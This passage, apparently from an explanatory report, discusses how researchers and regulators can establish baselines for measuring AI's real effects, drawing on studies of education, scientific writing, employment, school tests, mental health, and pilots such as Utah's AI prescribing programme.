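OpenAI is a partner in the trial and provides Estonia with ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools, along with technical support and access to its models. It also helped design the measures and delivers the tests through its own product. The University of Tartu, which leads the trial, helped build the app. The foundation that runs AI Leap commissioned the programme's risk assessment from the university's Centre for Ethics. According to Visak's slides, companies and founders provide half the funding, and universities are responsible for both developing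 the programme and studying its effects.

None of this proves bias. The supplier has the logs, and without them researchers would find it hard to study how students use the app. The risk assessment also lists 12 risks, including less honest learning and weaker relationships between teachers and students. Its first recommendation, on AI Leap's website, is to judge the programme by the goals of education. But a supplier that helps choose the measures may favour the ones on which its product does well, even without meaning to. OpenAI's November report recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. In Estonia, scores on ordinary school exams would be a useful check, because OpenAI neither wrote the exams nor marks them.

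### Taking the assistant away

Where everyone already has an assistant, researchers can study what happens when people lose it. This avoids having to find people who have never used AI, but it answers a different question. The effect of introducing a tool is the outcome with it minus the outcome for people who never had it. The effect of removing it is the outcome with it minus the outcome for people who used to have it. In an invented example, a worker completes 10 tasks a day without ever having had an assistant and 12 with one:

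| What using the assistant did to the worker | Tasks a day after losing it | Fall on removal | True gain from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Unaided skills got worse | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Worker learned from it | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the assistant makes it look more useful than it was if people's skills have declined, as some researchers suspect happened to the Polish colonoscopists, and less useful if people have learned from it. A team that stopped maintaining its templates when it adopted AI will also be slower without AI than it was before, until somebody rebuilds them.

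Outages remove an assistant briefly and without planning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support agents who had worked with an assistant did better during its outages than they had before they got it. The agents seem to have learned from its suggestions, so the drop during an outage would understate what the assistant had done for them. Outages also aren't random. If a system tends to fail on the busiest days, performance on those days would be worse even with the assistant working.

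A larger case came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using the records of more than 8,000 GitHub users. The Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

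The ban is good evidence of short-term disruption but poor evidence of how much ChatGPT had helped programmers. For the drop in output to measure that benefit, ChatGPT would have had to double programmers' output in its first four months. That is hard to believe, especially as output recovered while the ban was still in force. Some programmers probably lost time looking for a way around the ban, since the study found a jump in the use of tools that hide a user's location. Others may have gone back to their old methods after a couple of bad days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis by the same researchers, covered more than 36,000 users and found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones completed fewer routine tasks.

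Researchers can also pay people to abstain, as METR in effect did when it paid developers to do half their tasks without AI. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. With payment, researchers can randomly choose who abstains among those willing to do so, but the people who depend on a tool most may refuse any reasonable sum. Checking that somebody has given up AI is also harder than checking that they have deactivated one account, because AI is built into search engines and office software.

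The most informative removal studies include people who never had the tool. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%. When those students took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. Without the no-AI group, the researchers would have seen only that students did much better with the chatbot than without it, and might have concluded that it helped them learn.

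A smaller experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 210 American undergraduates, suggests the opposite. Reyes reports that students given AI learned more and that the gain was still present a week later. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but improved in style and relevance when they wrote unaided the following week. These delayed gains were larger among students who had asked AI to explain ideas than among those who had asked it to write text. Students chose how to use the tool, so this last comparison is not randomised, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, both experiments suggest that how people use an assistant affects how well they do once they no longer have it.

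### Facebook's spread through American colleges

The closest precedent for measuring a general-purpose product's effects across whole communities is a study of Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the opening dates to a national survey of college students' health that had been running since 2000, and compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived.

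The survey was not designed to study Facebook, so neither the company nor its critics could have influenced the questions. The questions were the same before and after Facebook arrived, and the survey covered students whether or not they joined. The estimate therefore includes harm to students who stayed off Facebook but lost out socially because their friends were on it. A trial that randomised individuals would have missed that harm.

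Facebook reached more selective colleges first, so the rollout was not random, and this result too depends on parallel trends. Facebook was also much simpler then than it is now. The effect is almost the same size as the improvement from paying people to leave Facebook, but that may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different measures more than ten years apart.

Facebook spread college by college because students could join only with an email address from a college it had already opened to, so students elsewhere had to wait. ChatGPT had no such restriction. When a university buys its students a licence today, most of them have already used the free version for years, so a health survey matched to the licence date would measure only the effect of a better subscription.

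## Can a missing baseline be rebuilt afterwards?

An evaluator without a baseline can sometimes use records that others kept for another purpose, as the Facebook researchers did with a student health survey. Journals keep old articles, governments and payroll companies record who works where, and most rich countries test their 15-year-olds every few years. These records all go back well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They show fairly well how far AI has spread in scientific writing, and they put a limit on how large its early effect on Danish pay could have been. They are much weaker evidence about young people's jobs, school results and mental health.

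### Word counts in scientific papers

Scientists often don't disclose that a chatbot helped them write a paper, but chatbots overuse certain words. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used those words to estimate how common chatbot help was. They took 14.4 million abstracts published between 2010 and June 2024 from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they drew a straight line through the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, and extended the line to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected.

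The idea comes from excess mortality, which researchers used to estimate the toll of COVID-19. They used data from earlier years to project deaths and counted the deaths above that projection, so they didn't have to rely on the causes listed on death certificates. Counting excess words likewise avoids asking scientists whether they used AI, though neither method can identify individual cases.

Two years of data are a weak basis for a projection, but Kobak and colleagues compensated by repeating the analysis for every year from 2013. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. During the pandemic, there were up to 189 excess words in a year, almost all related to the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory". In the first half of 2024 there were 382, nearly all of them style words. Ordinary changes in fashion or research topics had never produced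 a similar increase, so AI is by far the most likely cause.

The excess gives a lower bound on AI use. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected. Each abstract counts once, so AI must have helped with at least 4.5% of them. Combining 222 rarer words raised the minimum to about 11%, and a separate set of ten common words gave almost the same result. Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had processed at least 10% of abstracts. The true share had to be higher, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words, or add one to an abstract that would have contained it anyway.

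A follow-up by the same research group, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tries to close this gap. Suppose a share β of papers had help from AI. Let h be the share of human-written papers that contain a given word and a the share of AI-assisted papers that do. The share of all papers containing the word is then:

q = (1 − β)h + βa

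Rearranging gives β, and because a can't exceed 1, it also gives a minimum:

β = (q − h) / (a − h) ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but the formula gives a higher minimum of 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. The researchers then looked for a group of words so large that almost every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one. For such a group, a is close to 1, so the minimum should be close to the true share. They applied this method to 1.2 million full papers, with projections based on five years instead of two, and estimated that 89% of papers published in December 2025 had some help from AI, which could be as little as one edited paragraph. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

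The newer estimate depends more on the projection being right. Suppose that, without AI, 80% of papers would have contained at least one word from the group, and that 97.8% now do. The formula gives 89%. But people who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary, and if this alone had raised the 80% to 90%, the true share would be 78%. Other writers now avoid words like "delves" because they are associated with AI, which lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and don't know which is stronger. They note that their results broadly agree with surveys, including one in which over 70% of researchers said in mid-2025 that they used AI for help with writing. The method will keep getting less reliable as the projection extends further beyond the last year without ChatGPT.

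Comparing countries this way is also hard. The estimate for 2025 is 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the UK. South Korean authors probably use AI more for writing in English, but British authors may also be better at noticing and deleting the words it overuses.

Above all, these estimates measure AI use, not its effects. They can't show whether papers have become clearer or less reliable. To find that out, someone would have to judge the quality of old and new papers by the same standard.

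### Danish pay records

Denmark records its workers' earnings and hours every month, but not who uses a chatbot. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) therefore links these records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, such as software development, marketing and teaching. It then uses difference-in-differences to compare workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers in the same occupation who did not.

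Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but the older records show that they already did before ChatGPT existed. An analyst with data only from 2024 might have credited the chatbots with the difference. After allowing for this earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

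The chatbots may still have changed people's work, because someone who does more between nine and five works the same recorded hours. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and one in five users in supportive workplaces had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. The researchers would have missed these changes without the survey, but they also needed the pay records, since they might otherwise have assumed that the time savings had raised wages.

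Adopters were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. This is weak evidence of a benefit from AI, because people usually change occupation when the new one pays more.

The study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss any effect on the pay of a whole occupation. It also ends in December 2024, before coding agents and similar tools became common. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites a second round of Danish data that still showed no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them.

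### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They had no data on who used AI, so they sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

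Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have 19% more of the expected total than they do:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment is 19% below where it would have been, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

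The calculation uses less exposed jobs to estimate what would have happened to exposed jobs without AI. But construction workers and software developers differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and two other changes in 2022 could have affected them differently. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms ended their rapid pandemic hiring.

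Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates are a more plausible cause of the decline than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their main evidence is easy to check. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell for the rest of the year. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when very few large companies were using AI to produce anything.

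They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group loses some people to the next group but gains as many from the one below. This weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because only young workers were affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers aged out of the group hardly changed, and that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which people enter at more varied ages.

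On interest rates, they adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 4.6 |
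| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how software companies reacted in 2022. The gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

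Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. That doesn't settle the question either, because adjusting for education is right if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

The answer also depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and had lost them again by November 2022. Young workers in exposed jobs have lost about 30 points since the mid-2020 peak and about 17 since 2018–2019. Records that began in 2020 would have been badly misleading, but the longer series shows that the recent decline is more than a return to pre-pandemic levels.

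Frank and colleagues found from unemployment insurance claims that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. In their model, ChatGPT explains almost nothing once they allow for interest rates, and they call its launch "a faulty natural experiment". This is strong evidence against an early wave of AI layoffs, but it can't rule out a fall in hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Their analysis of LinkedIn profiles is more relevant to new graduates. People who graduated from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT appeared, but those data end in December 2024.

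That date matters because the payroll researchers accept that the decline before 2024 was at least partly due to other causes. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared young workers within the same firms, which removes anything that affected a firm's hiring as a whole, and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. In their latest revision, the results within firms still point the same way but depend more on the choice of sample.

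The payroll figures also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2.2 in a national survey, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 5.5 points. The ADP sample has few small firms. According to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration.

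Much of the decline before 2024 therefore probably had little to do with AI. The widening since then is harder to explain without AI, but nobody can say how much of the 19% AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to. The payrolls are an excellent record of employment, but they don't show which firms used AI or when.

### School tests before and after ChatGPT

Most countries held the 2022 round of the PISA tests for 15-year-olds before ChatGPT's release. The 2025 round was the first since generative AI became common, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The two rounds give dozens of countries an unplanned before-and-after comparison.

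Between the two rounds, average scores across 35 OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, and did not change in science, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* (2026). About 20 points correspond to a year of school. Reading scores had already been falling for a decade. The OECD (2026) puts their total fall since 2015 at 28 points, so they dropped by roughly 2 points a year before 2022 and by nearly 5 a year afterwards.

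The faster decline may not be due to chatbots, because the two groups of students also differ in other ways. Those who took the test in 2025 were about 10 years old when schools closed in 2020, while those who took it in 2022 were about 13. Losing months of school at 10 may do more lasting damage to reading. Phones and social media also changed between the two tests. The decline was 20 points among advantaged students and 4 among disadvantaged ones. This may be because advantaged students use AI more, or because something else affected them.

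Comparing countries could help. If reading scores fell most where students used chatbots most, and those countries had previously followed the same trend as the others, AI would become a more convincing explanation. Researchers can check those trends in PISA's earlier rounds. But only one round has taken place since ChatGPT's release, no country is without chatbots, and a pattern across a few dozen countries could easily be a coincidence. Science scores rose in the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Costa Rica and the Slovak Republic, where students could also use chatbots.

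The 20-point gap in science described earlier comes from the 2025 round and applies to students who used AI for specific schoolwork, such as summarising or drafting texts. It may exist because weaker students ask for more help. The OECD found that students who used AI every week for general purposes scored about the same as non-users, which is another reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. The gap therefore seems to depend heavily on why students use AI, and their reasons may reflect how well they were already doing.

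The 2022 results provide a rough check. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. If this had cost each of them 20 points, the average science score would have fallen by about 9 points:

0.46 × 20 ≈ 9

Science scores didn't fall. The students who use AI for specific tasks may not be the same 46%, and recovery from the pandemic could have hidden a loss. But anyone who reads the whole 20-point gap as harm has to explain what raised science scores by a similar amount in the same three years. A study that followed the same students from before they used chatbots would be far better. PISA can't do this because it tests different students each time.

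### Messages about psychosis and suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates are a good reason to make ChatGPT respond well to people in crisis, but they can't show whether ChatGPT makes crises more or less common.

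That depends on how many of the same people would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT:

| Share without ChatGPT | Share with it | Effect per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 500 more people |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | None |
| 0.20% | 0.15% | 500 fewer people |

OpenAI's estimate fits all three rows equally well, and health surveys can't easily supply the missing column. They usually ask whether someone has planned suicide in the past year, while OpenAI counts what people type in a week. Many people with such plans never mention them to a chatbot. If users came to trust ChatGPT more, more of them might confide in it, which would raise the 0.15% figure even if nobody felt worse. The measure also can't be applied to people who don't use ChatGPT, because they send it no messages.

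False alarms are a problem here, as they are for sepsis alerts. If software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, those errors alone would come to about 0.1% of users, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because clinicians were diagnosing psychosis long before ChatGPT. A team led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, such as by reinforcing delusions. This shows that clinicians are seeing such cases and what the cases look like, but it doesn't give a rate of harm. A note mentions a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks, so the search must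 have missed some cases. Some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, since people had delusions about radio and television too. Psychiatric records may also leave out people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis.

Researchers could instead count all new cases of psychosis before and after November 2022, whether or not the notes mention AI. But in a region with 1,000 new cases a year, the counts for two years would typically differ by about 45 through chance alone, so a 5% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. Changes in drug use or diagnosis could also easily cause an increase of that size. Researchers could also link a survey of chatbot use to health records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with pay, and compare users with non-users. But the survey would need to be enormous. If 3 people in 10,000 develop psychosis each year, a survey of 25,000 people would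 include only seven or eight new cases a year.

### What nobody recorded

An archive contains only what somebody once had a reason to record. Denmark has years of data on pay because employers need to know what people earn, but nobody needed to know how far workers trusted a computer's answers. PISA 2025 included a new test of computational problem-solving, a skill AI might well affect, so there are no scores from before ChatGPT to compare the results with. Dependence on chatbots can't have a baseline in the ordinary sense, since it was close to zero before they existed. But it would be very useful to know how long people used to work on a difficult problem before asking for help, or how often they asked a friend.

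A baseline can be hard to rebuild when the use of AI is poorly recorded, even if the outcome is recorded well. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) used existing records of electricity prices and power quality to estimate how AI affects the grid around data centres. It found price rises of up to 25% in the worst-affected area. Companies rarely reveal when or where they train a model, so the study relied mainly on model release dates. Training happens before release, so some of the heaviest electricity use may fall in the baseline period.

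Asking people to remember is a poor substitute for a baseline measured at the time. The developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI had saved them on work they had just done, and there is little reason to expect people to remember more accurately how confidently they wrote or programmed in 2021.

Surviving work is more useful than people's memories. A school that kept its exam essays from 2021 could mix them with this year's and have teachers mark them all without knowing the dates. If pupils wrote both sets by hand under the same conditions, the 2021 essays would provide a baseline for writing without AI. The marks would show whether the essays had got worse, but not whether pupils had become less confident that they could write one alone.

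## Who should collect baselines, and what does waiting cost?

The hospital, school or agency that will use an AI system is usually best placed to collect a baseline, because it already holds records of deaths, grades or errors. Few rules require this. Most rules require tests before release or monitoring afterwards, and neither shows what would have happened without the system.

### What the rules require

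The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A sepsis alert could keep passing this check without preventing any deaths, because the provider doesn't have to compare outcomes for patients with and without the alert.

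The provider may not have the data for such a comparison. The hospital knows who died, and although Article 72 allows for data from hospitals and other users, it doesn't itself require them to share any. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. The earlier text of the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* required the European Commission to set a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. The guidance could still recommend a baseline, but a company that waited for it could collect only three months of records, rather than a year's, before the first duties begin. Member states must also open regulatory sandboxes,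 which are supervised test programmes, by August 2027. These may include tests in real-world conditions, so they would be a natural place to try out comparison groups.

US federal agencies come closer to having to make a comparison. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that gives the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes".

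An agency can support this with numbers or "qualitative analysis", so a written argument that the system should be faster than current staff may be enough. The comparison is also based on a forecast. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system and update the assessment, but it doesn't have to measure what happens to people whose cases staff handle without AI.

Small, short pilots are exempt from these practices, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. The exemption is unfortunate because a pilot is often the last time that most of an agency is working without the system. People in a pilot must also be able to opt in and out when possible. That protects them, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, so an agency would have to randomise among the volunteers to make a fair comparison.

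Minimum practices of this kind have remained in place after a change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda to the same decade of advocacy.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far asked for views on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices once they are in ordinary use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) is neither draft nor final guidance. It acknowledges that companies test many devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave in a changing hospital. Most of its questions are about drift, a change in performance over time, and none is about how patients would have done without the device. The document uses "baseline" to mean an initial understanding of the device's own performance. Comparing later performance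 with that baseline can show that a device has got worse, but not that it ever helped.

The NAIAC, a committee that advised the US president, made the clearest official call for a baseline in its *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), which deals with AI for police forces. Contributors included an assistant chief of the Miami police, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of AI at Palantir, which sells software to governments. The committee recommended that federal police agencies test each tool in the field, establish "a baseline for operations without the tool", and publish the results even if they decide not to adopt it. Any measure the agencies choose must be available both with and without the tool.

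NAIAC also ranks the designs. Blind randomised trials, in which officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the AI, come first. Ordinary randomised trials, staggered rollouts, difference-in-differences and before-and-after comparisons follow, and comparisons of individual matched cases come last. One of its examples shows why the ranking matters. In Miami, the odds of clearing a violent crime were 66% higher when a technology centre had assisted the investigation. The researchers adjusted for the neighbourhood and type of crime, but if the centre tended to help where a camera had recorded something useful, those cases might have been easier to solve even without its help.

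M-25-21 came out seven months after this advice. Its minimum practices don't require an agency to name a testing method or publish the results of a field test.

In Britain, Frontier Economics advises public bodies to plan a baseline early and to consider randomised designs first. It also recommends a new evaluation whenever a tool moves to a new setting or changes significantly. Departments are not required to follow this guidance.

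| | Tests before use | Monitoring afterwards | Comparison with no system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Not required by Article 72 |
| OMB, M-25-21 | Required | Required | Required, but a qualitative forecast may be enough |
| FDA, 2025 request | Not the subject | Asks how companies do it | Not raised |
| Frontier Economics | Left to other guidance | Recommended | Recommended |
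| NAIAC | Recommended | Not the subject | Recommended |

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah offers an example of a cautious rollout that may still leave the main question open. In October 2026 the state began to let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, physicians check its work in three stages:

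| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

If physicians checking the first 100 prescriptions found no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below 3%, and if they found none in 500, it would probably be below 0.6%. These estimates assume that physicians notice the errors, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it. For the first 100 patients, Nolla could ask physicians to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

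The checks can't show whether patients' skin gets better because of the AI. Acne comes and goes, and people tend to look for treatment when it is bad, so many would improve over the next two months whatever they did. Others would have gotten the same cream from a doctor. Comparing the three stages wouldn't help much, since the patients and the season change along with the level of supervision.

Reports of the pilot describe no comparison group. The state's 12-month contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows outside auditors to receive data for "statistical validation, and evaluation", so the state may have planned a comparison group or could still add one. The department says its programme tests technologies in a "controlled, 12-month environment" before making policy. The test is controlled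 in the sense that it is supervised, but a controlled trial also needs a comparison group without the technology.

Nolla could compare its AI with physicians fairly easily. It could offer a random half of its applicants an online appointment with a physician at the same price, and ask everyone for photographs at the start and after eight weeks. If 40% of patients improved clearly with a physician and 50% with the AI, the trial would need about 770 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, only about 270 more than the 500 in the first two stages. Because acne is rarely dangerous, few people could object to assigning patients at random.

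Utah has already had a dispute about an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy describes data that compare the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians and rate every reported incident as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. These data are reassuring about the decisions, but don't show whether patients took their medicine more reliably.

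A baseline probably exists for renewals, at least. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the Doctronic pilot would track how regularly patients take their medicine and how promptly they get refills, and pharmacies should have the dates of each patient's earlier refills. Analysts would have to watch for regression to the mean, since patients may be most likely to try the service just after running out of pills. Similar patients who kept using their usual clinic could show how large that effect is. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, also lists pilots for refills and pelvic floor therapy, so Utah will have several more chances to build in a comparison.

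### Who gains from finding out?

A company that sells an AI system has little reason to measure what happens without it. If customers already believe the system works, a good result adds few sales, while a null result could lose many. The company can also satisfy most buyers with an accuracy figure, which is cheaper to produce and usually more flattering.

Buyers have a reason to wait for someone else to run a trial. A hospital that runs one pays for the analysts and puts up with the delay, but every other hospital can use the result for free. Managers who have just spent millions on a system may also prefer not to learn that it changed nothing.

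The data are also split between organizations. OpenAI can see how often students use ChatGPT but doesn't have their exam results. Schools have the results but can't see what students do at home, so neither can estimate an effect alone. Contracts can help, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to consider terms on monitoring and evaluation when they buy AI. A hospital could go further and refuse to buy a system unless the supplier provides a silent mode, usage logs and a dated list of updates.

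Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact in 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each one from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation detailed enough to understand properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

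That gap exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics, so the averages include zeros for developers that never mentioned bias but not for universities that never studied it. The developers' own trend is harder to explain away, as their reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after 2023, although companies had shown they could do it. One employee told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This came from one of only ten interviews, but it is consistent with the decline in reporting.

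Outsiders can't fill every gap. Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report reliably on things like the cost of training a model or the working conditions of the people who label its data. Their survey covers the models themselves and leaves out later effects on people and society, such as inequality or lost trust, so even a perfect score wouldn't measure a model's effect on deaths, grades or jobs.

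Public money is the obvious remedy, because the result benefits everyone. NAIAC proposed that the US government fund tests across several police forces at once, with grants for equipment and researchers. Joint testing is sensible because a small force has too few cases to learn much by itself. NAIAC also proposed excusing a federal agency from testing a tool that another agency had already tested under very similar conditions.

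Insurers could also help by paying extra for a new system only at hospitals that take part in a comparison, including those still waiting for it. Medicare's higher payments, by contrast, encouraged American radiologists to adopt computer-aided detection years before Fenton's team reported its effects.

No single buyer can collect a baseline for a general-purpose assistant, since its effects spread across the whole population. National statistics offices, exam boards and health registries are better placed to do this. They should add questions about AI use to their existing surveys and keep the other questions unchanged, so that a baseline exists before the next major change in AI.

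### The case against waiting

If an AI system works, waiting to find out harms the people it would have helped. At Kaiser Permanente, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the deterioration alert prevented about 3 deaths for every 1,000 ward patients. If the estimate is right, about 30 more patients would die if a hospital with 10,000 ward patients a year waited a year to use the alert. Some of their families might learn that the hospital already owned the software and had left it off.

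Doctors normally justify a randomised trial by their uncertainty about which treatment is better. Once early studies suggest a benefit, that uncertainty shrinks, and it becomes harder to justify randomly assigning patients to a ward without the alert. Pupils in a school with too few teachers have a similar complaint about going without the tutor, because they can't repeat the year if it turns out to be good.

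Trials also take staff time, and money that a hospital could spend on nurses. Hospitals often change their rotas, forms and equipment without a randomised trial, so it may seem arbitrary to require one for software. AI also changes so quickly that a two-year trial may produce results for a version nobody uses any more. By then, staff in the comparison group may have started using other AI tools on their own phones, which would leave no group without AI to compare against.

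These objections are serious, and sometimes they outweigh the case for waiting. For example, it isn't worth delaying a system for a year to confirm a benefit that several good trials have already found in similar hospitals.

### When waiting is worth it

Often, nobody has to wait longer than they would have anyway. Kaiser took two and a half years to reach 19 hospitals because it had a limited number of installation teams. Some hospitals have to go last in a rollout like that, and a lottery is fairer than favoring the managers with the best connections. If some hospitals clearly need the system more, they can go first, with lots drawn among hospitals of similar need, as Kaiser did with its first three. Frontier Economics advises teams to take any plan that withholds a system to an ethics committee, which can also require the wait to end early if the results become clear.

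Collecting a baseline need not delay deployment. Hospitals already record deaths and treatment times, and they can run the software in silent mode while they train staff, as Duke did. NAIAC notes that once an agency has designed a field test, each additional measure usually adds little cost. Once staff are ready to act on the alerts, staying in silent mode withholds information that might help patients, so the length of the silent period should depend on what the hospital still needs to learn.

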